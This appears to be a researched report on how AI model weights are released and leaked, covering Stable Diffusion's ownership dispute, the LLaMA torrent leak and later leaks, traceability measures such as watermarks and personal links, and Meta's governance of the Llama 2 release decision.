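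Competitors with an account can also send a hosted model a large number of prompts and train their own model on the answers. This method, known as distillation, doesn't require the hosted model's weights. The company hosting the model can limit or close suspicious accounts, but it can't take back answers it has already sent. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much time distillation saves because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

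Computing power is the main obstacle, although it gets cheaper. OPT-175B's final training run cost perhaps $1.7 million, about a seventh of GPT-3's, mainly because newer chips did more computation per dollar. But the leading developers keep spending more, and the chips are unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, home of the developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. A gap of only a few months despite that imbalance suggests that the factors shortening it are strong.

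User feedback may give closed developers another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they could pull ahead by training models directly on it. A developer who publishes weights doesn't automatically receive that feedback when others run the model.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers who want to publish often argue that withholding is pointless because a comparable model will soon be public. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June 2026 that freely available models had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected cyber defenders since April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American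 models.

The delay before a comparable model arrived had some value. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction helped. Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six versions.

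Another developer being able to release a similar model does not mean that one will. Suppose 12 developers have similar models, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing. If one of them withholds its model, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the other 11 will publish. If it publishes instead, it makes publication certain and probably brings the date forward.

Developers' decisions about releasing weights influence one another. Hugging Face held back its larger GPT-2 model in 2019 because OpenAI had done so. But when OpenAI restricted GPT-3, Meta and BigScience built open counterparts, partly because researchers couldn't get the original.

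The argument also undermines the case for publishing. If an equivalent model is about to appear anyway, researchers and small businesses will soon get most of the benefits without this developer's help. By waiting, the developer would mainly lose the credit and customers that come from being first.

The argument that another developer would publish anyway can become true when everyone relies on it. If two developers have equally dangerous models, each might gain 2 points in reputation and customers from publishing, but lose 5 points if either model became public, because attackers would use it against them. Publishing the second model would do no further harm. A developer that expects the other to wait does better by waiting too, since publishing would leave it 3 points worse off. But if it expects the other to publish, it will lose the 5 points whatever it does, so it publishes to recover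 2. If both expect the other to publish, both do so and lose 3 points each, and each can say that the other would have published anyway. Neither would have lost anything if both had trusted the other to wait.

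## Who had the right to publish Stable Diffusion?

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, was a joint project, and several organisations had access to its weights. By contrast, the groups that replicated GPT-2 and GPT-3 each trained their own model and could publish or withhold it as they liked. Stable Diffusion's weights first became public in August 2022. Two months later, one partner published a newer version, 1.5, and another asked for its removal.

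Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text description. It works on a compressed form of the image, which saves a lot of computation. The weights took up only a few gigabytes and the model could run on a consumer graphics card, so anyone who obtained the weights could use it at home.

### What each partner contributed

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Getty Images, a photo agency, brought against the London company Stability AI over the use of Getty's pictures in training. The court had to decide who had released the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Its judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), quotes the partners' private emails and chat messages.

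| Partner | Contribution | Basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich | The underlying method and code, and the work of Robin Rombach | The licence named Rombach as a copyright owner, and CompVis controlled the web pages that carried the weights |
| Runway, a company that makes creative software | The work of Patrick Esser, who led the project with Rombach | The licence also named Esser |
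| Stability AI | Computing power, help from its own researchers, and publicity | It paid for the training |
| LAION, a German non-profit | A dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images | It supplied the data, but the licence did not name it |

The licence listed the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". It named two people instead of their employers, and "contributors" could have covered any of the partners.

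Björn Ommer, the professor who headed CompVis, and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, later disagreed about who deserved credit. Ommer said that Stability AI hadn't known about the model when his group created it, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as one collaborator among several. Ommer's statement fits Stable Diffusion less well than the earlier model it was based on. CompVis published that earlier model in December 2021 without Stability AI's involvement, but Stability AI was discussing Stable Diffusion's training with Rombach and Esser by June 2022.

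Stability AI's account varied with the audience. In June 2022 Mostaque sought support for "our cutting edge open image model". Brooks (2023), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said it had taken over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. In the Getty case, where the company could have been liable if it was responsible for the release, it argued that CompVis had published the first versions, and that there was no sign Stability AI had received anything but goodwill for its computing power.

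The judge agreed that CompVis had published the weights. She read Mostaque's "our" as a collaborator's way of speaking and found no basis for calling Stability AI the "moving force" behind publication on CompVis's pages. However, she had little witness evidence on this point, and Getty had not argued that the partners were jointly liable. Her finding therefore settles Stability AI's liability for those pages but leaves open who owned the weights.

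### The August 2022 release

On 26 July 2022 Mostaque told a group chat of staff and partners that they would announce the model on 5 August and release it then through both CompVis's and Stability AI's pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. He said Esser and Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, which permits almost any use. Christoph Schuhmann of LAION asked why they shouldn't release another version immediately. Mostaque answered that he didn't trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so he apparently worried that too many copies would circulate early.

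Most of that plan changed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, dated 10 August, offered gated access to the weights, open only to researchers who applied. Just over a thousand researchers received it at this stage, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Meanwhile, more than 10,000 people were testing a hosted version and making 1.7 million images a day.

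The French news site ActuIA reports that Stable Diffusion leaked before its public release and that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. It is not clear who leaked the weights. Researchers had received version 1.3, which was slightly less trained than version 1.4, the one Stability AI recommended to the public on 22 August. If a researcher leaked the model, people would have had it at most 12 days early.

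Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* directed users to CompVis's pages for the weights. The partners had replaced the Apache licence with CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the same terms. The software also came with a classifier to remove unwanted images, but users could turn it off because it ran on their own computers.

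Mostaque gave the others the dates, but the messages don't show whether he chose them alone. It is even less clear who chose the licence. Stability AI said the legal and ethics teams at Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, helped prepare the release. Those teams may have argued for the licence's restrictions, but the published messages don't show how Rombach and Esser came to accept them.

Ommer told re:publica, a German conference on digital society, that he published openly to widen access to image generators, which had required so much computing power that only a few large companies seemed likely to develop them further. He also thought the timing was right because people generally wouldn't mistake the images for real photographs yet. That second reason applied only to the images of 2022, but the release also let other people train the model further.

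Two days before the researcher release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested a different name for the open, unfiltered academic model. He warned that if someone made "horrible things" with it, the public might blame Stability AI's filtered service, because both were called Stable Diffusion. The partners kept the shared name, and it became part of the next dispute.

### The dispute over version 1.5

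Stability AI had promised in August to release improved versions soon. By October some users were complaining that version 1.5 was weeks overdue.

By then the company was under political pressure. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, had complained about the August release in a letter to the US national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. According to the letter, republished by Vote Smart, people had posted generated photos of badly beaten Asian women, and pornography, some of it portraying real people. Eshoo also quoted Mostaque telling users to make offensive images on their own hardware once the model was out.

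Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face on 20 October. The edit history of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) shows that a Hugging Face employee created the page's description that day, so at least some of Hugging Face's staff seem to have regarded it as a normal release.

In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced that Stability AI had requested a takedown and called the model "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face said it didn't know what agreements existed between Stability AI and the company that had published the model. It marked the page as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

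Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that version 1.5 continued research Esser and Rombach had already published. He said there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation".

Stability AI's request, as Hugging Face reported it, was about ownership. The company's case for caution appears in the discussion only second-hand, in comments by users who had read an article about the delay. They understood that the company wanted to make sexual and other abusive images harder to produce before releasing version 1.5, and several blamed the delay on Eshoo's intervention. Some thought the effort was pointless because anyone could already make such images with version 1.4. Others accused Runway of trading on a name that the public associated with Stability AI.

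Stability AI's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion. The notice gave no reason. One user guessed that Stability AI had misunderstood the licence or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

Another user argued that nobody could steal version 1.5, because it was made by further training an earlier version whose licence let anyone distribute "Derivatives of the Model". They applied the same reasoning to models stolen that month from NovelAI, a company that had built on Stable Diffusion. The licence's broad definition of derivatives gives the argument some support. But permission to distribute a model doesn't oblige its developer to hand over an unpublished version, and it wouldn't necessarily cancel a separate promise to keep that version private, though the withdrawal meant that the question was never tested.

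On the public evidence, Runway had the stronger case. Esser had led the work with Rombach, the licence named him as an owner, and a donation of computing power doesn't normally give the donor control over what the recipient makes with it. Stability AI later argued in court that it had received only goodwill in return, which also fits Runway's account, although that argument concerned versions 1.1 to 1.4. The High Court of Justice called version 1.5 "unofficial", but Getty had dropped that version from its case, so the judge had no reason to decide who could publish it. A private agreement about version 1.5 could change this conclusion.

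### Why each partner could act alone

When organizations develop a model together, several of them tend to end up with copies of the weights. Esser and Rombach needed the weights to work on them, and Stability AI paid for the computers used in training. Hugging Face then received copies to host. By the time the partners disagreed about version 1.5, Runway could upload it without asking anyone for the files.

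Rombach joined Stability AI as head of research in the autumn of 2022, while Esser was at Runway. The project's two leaders had started it as a collaboration between a university and a company, but they soon worked for companies that disagreed about the model.

Three kinds of contract term could have changed the outcome:

- **Ownership:** The partners could have agreed who owned each version, including versions that one of them trained further. Naming the organisations as owners would have prevented some of the confusion over the rights of Rombach, Esser and their employers.
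- **Custody:** They could have kept the unpublished weights on servers with output limits of the kind that RAND later recommended. Anyone leaving the project would have lost access.
- **Consent:** They could have required written approval from every partner before anyone published a new version, with a deadline so that one partner couldn't delay a release forever. The licence would also have needed to exclude unpublished versions from its permission to redistribute.

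Terms on ownership and consent would have established who had the formal authority to publish. Runway might have waited if publishing had clearly breached a contract, and Hugging Face would have had firmer evidence to judge than two conflicting statements. But only terms on who could hold the weights would have reduced the number of organisations able to publish them on their own.

The loose arrangement that let Runway act alone may also have made the collaboration possible. CompVis was an academic group that published its code and models, and it might have refused computing power that came with a veto over publication. Strict control over the weights would also have been at odds with Stability AI's presentation of the project as a way to make image generation available to everyone.

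### Later misuse and the contested two months

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, reports in *Stable Diffusion* that people have used the model to create images of the sexual abuse of babies and toddlers and have sold them online. It adds that a July 2023 update was meant to block some of the most objectionable content, but users could remove the protections or keep using older versions. The organisation doesn't say which version produced the abuse images.

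People have also adapted open image generators to depict specific individuals. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of models on Hugging Face and a similar site, Civitai. Of the models that imitated identifiable people, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for sexual images without consent. The sites' rules already banned such models. The figures cover Flux, a rival family of generators, as well as Stable Diffusion, and they count models, not the images people made or the women harmed.

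None of this evidence distinguishes version 1.5 from its predecessors, so the added risk of releasing it is hard to estimate. Runway published version 1.5 fifty-nine days after the public release of version 1.4. By 17 October, according to a Stability AI press release, people had downloaded the open model more than 200,000 times. Withholding version 1.5 for longer could not have taken those copies back or stopped their users from making sexual images. At most, it would have denied those users the new version's improvements.

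If Runway had waited longer, Stability AI's version 2.0 might have been the first major public update, and some app developers might have built on it instead of 1.5. Stability AI published version 2.0 on 24 November, 35 days after Runway's release. It had trained the model from scratch on data filtered to remove sexual content, and Fortune (2022) reported that the model was harder to use for sexual images or pictures of celebrities. Many users disliked these restrictions, though, and could have stayed with version 1.4.

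Stability AI also could not easily have made version 1.5 safe in the meantime. The Decoder reported Mostaque as saying that it was difficult to remove content from a trained model and much easier to add it. This also limited what version 2.0 could achieve, because users could train it on the missing material. Runway eventually took down its page for version 1.5, but ZXC172 has uploaded an archival copy as *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

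Two extra months would probably have been more useful before the August release. The partners knew that the training data contained adult material, because the documentation for versions 1.1 to 1.4 listed it as a limitation. Stability AI had said that training took about a month on 4,000 chips, so two months might have been enough to filter the data and train the model again. That would not have stopped people willing to retrain the model themselves, but the first version everyone could download would have been worse at making sexual images.

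## How did LLaMA and other restricted models leak?

Meta trained LLaMA, a family of language models, and clearly had the formal authority to release it, whereas Stable Diffusion's partners disagreed about who could publish that model. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a way for anyone to download them.

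Many people wanted a copy because LLaMA was very good for its size. It came in four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was 13 times larger, on many benchmarks. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, that version could run on a single data-centre chip, which cost a few dollars an hour to rent. Meta had offered OPT-175B on similar terms the year before, but that model needed far more hardware, so fewer people could have used a leaked copy.

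### Who could get the weights

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) called the launch a public release, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta considered applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it chose these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over Galactica, a language model for science whose public demo it had withdrawn after three days in November 2022. Asked why LLaMA was restricted, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, replied that people had said the last language model Meta made available to everyone would destroy the fabric of society (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). Neither LeCun's reply nor the announcement names the person who chose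 gated access.

It is unclear how many people had the weights when they leaked. The nearest public figure is from July 2023, when Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. That figure doesn't show how many requests Meta approved, and most of the requests probably came after the leak had made the model famous. Nevo had the impression that Meta approved almost anyone who asked nicely, which suggests a high approval rate but doesn't indicate how many applications Meta had processed in the first week.

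The number of recipients matters because small individual risks add up. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Meta could therefore have had good reason to trust every applicant and still have been likely to suffer a leak.

### What the torrent contained

The 4chan post linked to a BitTorrent download. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to a Thursday, which would be 2 March, while The Verge gives 3 March. The poster used the name "llamanon" and shared the smallest and largest versions of the model.

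Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* described this as mockery of the application process.

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official version and told The Verge that they matched. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin, but Joelle Pineau, who managed its AI research, said in a statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

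Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, described how he got LLaMA in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and later published the transcript. He had started downloading the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files he had already downloaded and found a working link to Meta's servers. Downloading from there was so much faster that he was using LLaMA about half an hour later.

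Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, but by then he had his own copy. He left a party at about two in the morning to put the files online himself, and finished 90 minutes later. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model from him.

Meta reacted quickly after Presser advertised the link, but by his account the link had been in a public torrent all along, and anyone who looked through the files could have used it. If Meta had closed the link sooner, it could have avoided distributing its own leaked model, though the torrent would still have worked.

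### Could Meta trace the leaker?

Presser saw that the torrent contained a link to Meta's servers and that the link later stopped working. He inferred that Meta had generated it for one approved applicant, who had leaked the files and included the link by accident. He would have been "shocked" if Meta didn't compare the link with a list of those it had sent out, but he had never seen such a list and was guessing at how Meta's approval system worked.

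His guess is plausible, since personal download links are common. A match would still identify only an application, not a person, because the applicant could have forwarded the link to a colleague, applied under a false name or had their email account broken into. Pineau's statement fits a dishonest applicant at least as well as a genuine researcher who broke the terms.

Presser also doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the company had been sending links to outsiders. The link makes an outsider more likely, but an employee could have obtained one too.

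If the leaked files were identical to those Meta sent other researchers, as Di Ferrante's comparison suggests, Meta had not put a different hidden mark in each recipient's weights. The link may then have been the only evidence in the torrent pointing to a particular recipient. The Verge doesn't explain how he compared the files, though, so he might have missed a small difference.

Meta may have traced the leak privately. In public it named nobody, and the leaker is known only by the 4chan pseudonym.

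### Meta's takedown requests

Meta kept its release policy. A spokesperson told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the company still believed its approach balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Fortune (2023) reported that Meta did not intend to give up open research. But in 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict LLaMA had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

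Meta also tried to remove the copies. Within days of the leak, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared a notice that Meta had asked for a user's LLaMA repository to be taken down, and warned people not to upload the weights.

On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's repository, llama-dl. The *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) stated that most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's copyright, so GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

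GitHub probably removed mostly directions to the weights, not 403 copies of LLaMA. Presser had written a script that downloaded the weights from his own storage, and Meta accused the repository of hosting the files "and/or facilitating" their download. Removing directions can be worthwhile because casual users rely on them, but the torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks and had no central server that Meta could complain to.

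Meta's copyright claim was also uncertain, because copyright protects works by human authors and US courts had not settled whether it covers numbers that a computer calculates in training. GitHub did not have to settle this either, because it could act on Meta's sworn statement and leave the repository's owner to object.

Takedowns have not become much more effective since. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, but no model weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a copyright request removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed up. People can't translate weights into another programming language, but they can retrain them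 or merge them with another model's until the files no longer match the original.

### How quickly people adapted LLaMA

The leaked model's output disappointed early users. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which controlled how the model picked each word and did nothing to stop it repeating itself. He changed a few of them and decided that LLaMA was close to GPT-3 in quality. He based this mainly on its answers about Star Trek, but Meta's benchmark results also supported his view.

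The next obstacle was hardware. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own the equipment to run the largest version. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, reduced this problem by writing llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Willison described it on 11 March, about eight days after the leak, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*.

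The program relied on quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Going from the usual 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough for a laptop's memory. The largest version shrinks from 130 gigabytes to about 33. Rounding the weights makes the answers slightly worse, but many users would accept that to run the model at home.

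People outside Meta made LLaMA better at conversation. Meta had trained it only to continue text, so unlike ChatGPT, it did not reliably follow instructions. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Eric Wang then published code that could do similar training within hours on one high-end gaming graphics card.

Wang used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjust them. The resulting file was small, so it was easy to share, and it didn't contain Meta's weights, so it was less clearly covered by Meta's licence. But it was useless without a copy of LLaMA, which gave people another reason to download the leaked files.

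A Google researcher described these developments in an internal memo, which also leaked that spring. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. The researcher argued that outsiders were improving small models faster than Google could improve large ones. Some projects had spent as little as $100 to $300 on training. The researcher considered Meta "the one clear winner" because so many people were now improving its model for free.

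The memo is good evidence of how seriously at least one person at Google took the leak, but its timeline is unreliable. It dates Gerganov's laptop version to 18 March, a week after Willison wrote about it, and Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, to 19 March, though it links to an announcement from 30 March. The low costs can also mislead, because they cover only the fine-tuning and not the far larger sum Meta had spent on training the original model.

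Its claims about quality were also optimistic. When researchers at Berkeley compared their LLaMA-based chatbot, Koala, with ChatGPT, users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Those with a preference chose ChatGPT slightly more often.

### What the leak added

The teams at Stanford and Berkeley could probably have built their chatbots without the leak, using approved copies of LLaMA, because they were the kind of applicants Meta had in mind. Hobbyists were less likely to be approved. The leak also changed who could use the results. Without it, a Stanford researcher could have published a LoRA file for LLaMA, but only people Meta had approved could have run it.

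The leak came about four and a half months before Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. It is hard to estimate how much sooner the leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality, because without it Llama 2's weights might have come out later or not at all. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders and that people had urged them to publish the next one.

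Some experts expected immediate harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without any documented cases. They did not count student cheating or websites full of AI-written filler.

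Evidence of harm was still thin three months later. In a June 2023 letter to Meta, two U.S. senators listed harmful answers that LLaMA would give, but their examples of actual use included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. Fraud committed with a private copy would be hard to trace to LLaMA, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless.

A more serious example came in November 2024, when, according to Goldman, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Even if that version was the original LLaMA, the army could have gotten it from an approved researcher instead of the torrent.

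Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about what the leak implied for later models. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes his argument that nobody fully understands what such models can do. Each widely distributed model therefore gives someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having misused LLaMA, and it applies equally to deliberate releases and leaks.

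Chris Meserole, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Malicious users could get LLaMA from the torrent, while people who respected the licence still needed Meta's permission. He was right about companies and universities with lawyers to consult, but many individuals ignored the licence, and prosecuting them was impractical, according to the Google memo.

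### Three other leaks

Restricted weights have also leaked through an intruder, a customer and an early copy of a model that was about to be published.

| Model | When it leaked | Route | Who had the weights beforehand | What is publicly known about the leaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models | October 2022 | Someone broke into the company's systems | NovelAI | An outside intruder |
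| LLaMA | March 2023 | Someone shared a torrent that included a download link from Meta | Meta and approved researchers | A pseudonym |
| Miqu | January 2024 | A customer's employee uploaded the files | Mistral and some early customers | The leaker's type of employer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Someone posted the files about a day early | Meta and probably its launch partners | Nothing established |

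NovelAI sells access to text and image generators, and it adapted its image models from Stable Diffusion. An intruder took its source code and weights, and both soon appeared on 4chan. NovelAI, unlike Meta, had not given its weights to outside researchers, so preventing this leak would have required better security rather than more careful vetting of applicants.

Nearly two months after the theft, Anlatan (2022), the company behind NovelAI, was still trying to remove copies. It asked GitHub to take down a repository that linked to the stolen software and included some of its code. This was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user. The complaint also listed 23 forks, many with "4chan" in their names. Anlatan had a firmer copyright claim than Meta did, because people had written the code.

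NovelAI itself eventually released *nai-anime-v1-full*, which it described as its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. The file history dates the release to 20 August, apparently in 2024. By then the company had newer models to sell, so the old weights were worth much less to it than when the intruder took them.

Miqu was an early model from the French company Mistral. It appeared on Hugging Face in late January 2024 under an unfamiliar name, and users noticed that it wrote like Mistral's models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said Mistral had built the model on top of Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

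Mensch said the leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark. He did not explain how the watermark worked or whether Mistral had used it to find the source. Mistral may have known which customers had received that version, and a short list of recipients could have been enough to identify the source. The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it.

Mensch responded mildly. He called Miqu an old model, suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and named neither the employee nor the customer. Mistral had a better model on the way, so it had little to gain from suing a customer. It might have reacted differently if the employee had leaked its best model.

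The leak of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest language model, mattered least because Meta already planned to publish the weights on 23 July 2024. The leak brought public access forward by about a day. The files totaled about 810 gigabytes (405 billion parameters at 16 bits each), so many people would still have been downloading them when the official version came out.

Cloud companies that want to offer a model on release day need the weights in advance, so the leaker may have worked for one of Meta's partners, but could equally have worked at Meta. Identifying the leaker would have helped Meta protect later launches, but the company had little reason to pursue copies of a file it was about to give away.

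A leak before a planned release takes away the developer's last chance to change its mind. If Meta had found a serious flaw the evening before release, it could no longer have kept the weights private. The 2022 leak of Stable Diffusion took a similar option away from its developers.

### Watermarks, personal links and contracts

Developers can watermark weights in two main ways. They can make tiny changes to each recipient's copy and record who received which version. If a copy leaks, they look for the matching pattern. They can also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, which may let them recognise it even when someone else is running it and they can't inspect the files. Either kind of mark may weaken or disappear when people quantise the weights, fine-tune them or merge them with another model's.

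A watermark can prevent a leak only by deterring people who know about it and expect the developer to act, since it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. It is less of a deterrent to an outside intruder, because the mark in a stolen copy identifies the company it was stolen from.

Deterrence could still make a large difference when there are many recipients. In the earlier example, 1,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, so the overall risk was 63%. If the fear of being caught made each of them ten times less likely to leak, the overall risk would fall to about 10%. Giving the weights to only 100 people would reduce it by the same amount. A developer that wants to share a model widely therefore has good reason to tell recipients that their copies are traceable.

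Personal download links take less effort and offer some protection before a leak. A developer can make each link expire after one download, or notice when one is suddenly used from many places. A one-download limit would have stopped Presser's followers from fetching LLaMA from Meta's servers. It would not have stopped the original recipient, who needed only one download, and a careful leaker would leave the link out of the torrent.

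Contracts can limit what an honest recipient does, for example by requiring an organisation to restrict access to named staff, report a loss and delete the files when a project ends. After a leak, they give the developer a claim against whoever signed. The thousands of people who later download the model have signed nothing, so the developer has to rely on copyright or trade secret law against them.

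This legal uncertainty can still discourage businesses. Willison pointed out that people could run the leaked LLaMA at home but might not be able to build a commercial product on it legally. A company that planned to sell software or raise money had a reason to wait for a model with a clear licence. Licences and contracts therefore protected some of LLaMA's commercial value after the leak, but did almost nothing to prevent private misuse.

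None of these measures could have kept the weights from a recipient willing to accept the consequences. Hosted access could have, but it would also have prevented much of the research Meta wanted to encourage, such as studies of how a model works internally. Meta could have sent its partners encrypted files of Llama 3.1 405B and released the key on launch day, but the partners could not have tested the model beforehand.

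Leaks can also make developers less willing to share. Biderman warned that ignoring a company's terms would create "a more adversarial relationship" between researchers and the public, and make it harder for people to release models. Tracing a leak to its source could protect honest researchers if developers blamed the person responsible instead of tightening access for everyone. But a developer that names a leaker draws attention to its own failure and risks a public argument with a university or customer. Meta and Mistral kept quiet about who was responsible, so future recipients had little evidence that a leaker would face any penalty.

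## Who decided that Meta and xAI would publish their weights?

After LLaMA leaked, Meta had to decide how to release its successor, Llama 2. On 18 July 2023 it published the weights and let most businesses use them for free. Several people involved in the debate over the release later told Goldman that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made the decision himself. Elon Musk appears to have had similar power over releases at his AI company, xAI, but there are few accounts of any debate there.

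### The Llama 2 decision

Developers who liked the leaked model asked Meta to publish the next one so that they could run and adapt it themselves. A law firm, for example, might want to train a specialised legal model and own the result. The developers messaged Zuckerberg, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and chief AI scientist Yann LeCun directly. Meta's leaders began holding weekly calls to discuss what to do.

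LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research team, argued for publishing the weights. They expected an open model to improve faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. LeCun had long held this view. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would open-source its work.

Other executives worried that customers who got used to a free model might never pay for one, and that Meta could face legal trouble if somebody used the model for a hacking spree. Galactica and LLaMA had also brought the company a lot of criticism within a few months. Goldman doesn't identify the executives who objected or say how many there were.

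Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle", according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI. LeCun recalled that Zuckerberg then made the final decision, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

LeCun had been on the winning side and was speaking more than a year later, when Llama had become a success, so the opposition may have been stronger than his account suggests. But he had little to gain by crediting Zuckerberg with a decision he could have claimed for himself. Zuckerberg had also hinted at the decision in June 2023, when he reaffirmed Meta's "open science-based approach" to AI research to staff at a company meeting.

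Meta kept Llama 2's training data private. It also restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a rule that affected few companies apart from its largest rivals.

Meta published Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back a 34-billion version it had also trained. Meta said in its technical paper that it was delaying that version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, meaning to have testers try to provoke harmful answers. It never published the general 34-billion model, but five weeks after the Llama 2 launch it published Code Llama, which included a 34-billion version made by training Llama 2 further on computer code.

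### Why nobody at Meta could overrule Zuckerberg

Meta has two classes of shares. The shares that most investors buy carry one vote each, and the shares that Zuckerberg holds carry ten. This gives him roughly 61% of the votes, though he owns only about 13.5% of the shares.

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its chief executive. At most large companies, a board that opposed a release could order the chief executive to cancel it, and dismiss them if they refused. Meta's directors have the same legal powers, but Zuckerberg can replace them. The executives on the weekly calls had even less protection, because they worked for him.

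Outside shareholders can still sell their shares, propose resolutions that Zuckerberg can vote down, or sue if they think the directors have broken their legal duties. Selling can have some effect. Meta's share price fell to a seven-year low in 2022 while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual worlds, and the company later laid off thousands of people, but he remained in charge. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with him, told Goldman it wasn't appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions" of Llama, but he could only try to persuade Zuckerberg.

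Staff have more ways to influence a release. They can argue for one, as LeCun and Pineau did. The people who test a model can report that they need more time, which may be what happened with the 34-billion-parameter version. Researchers whom Meta would struggle to replace can threaten to leave.

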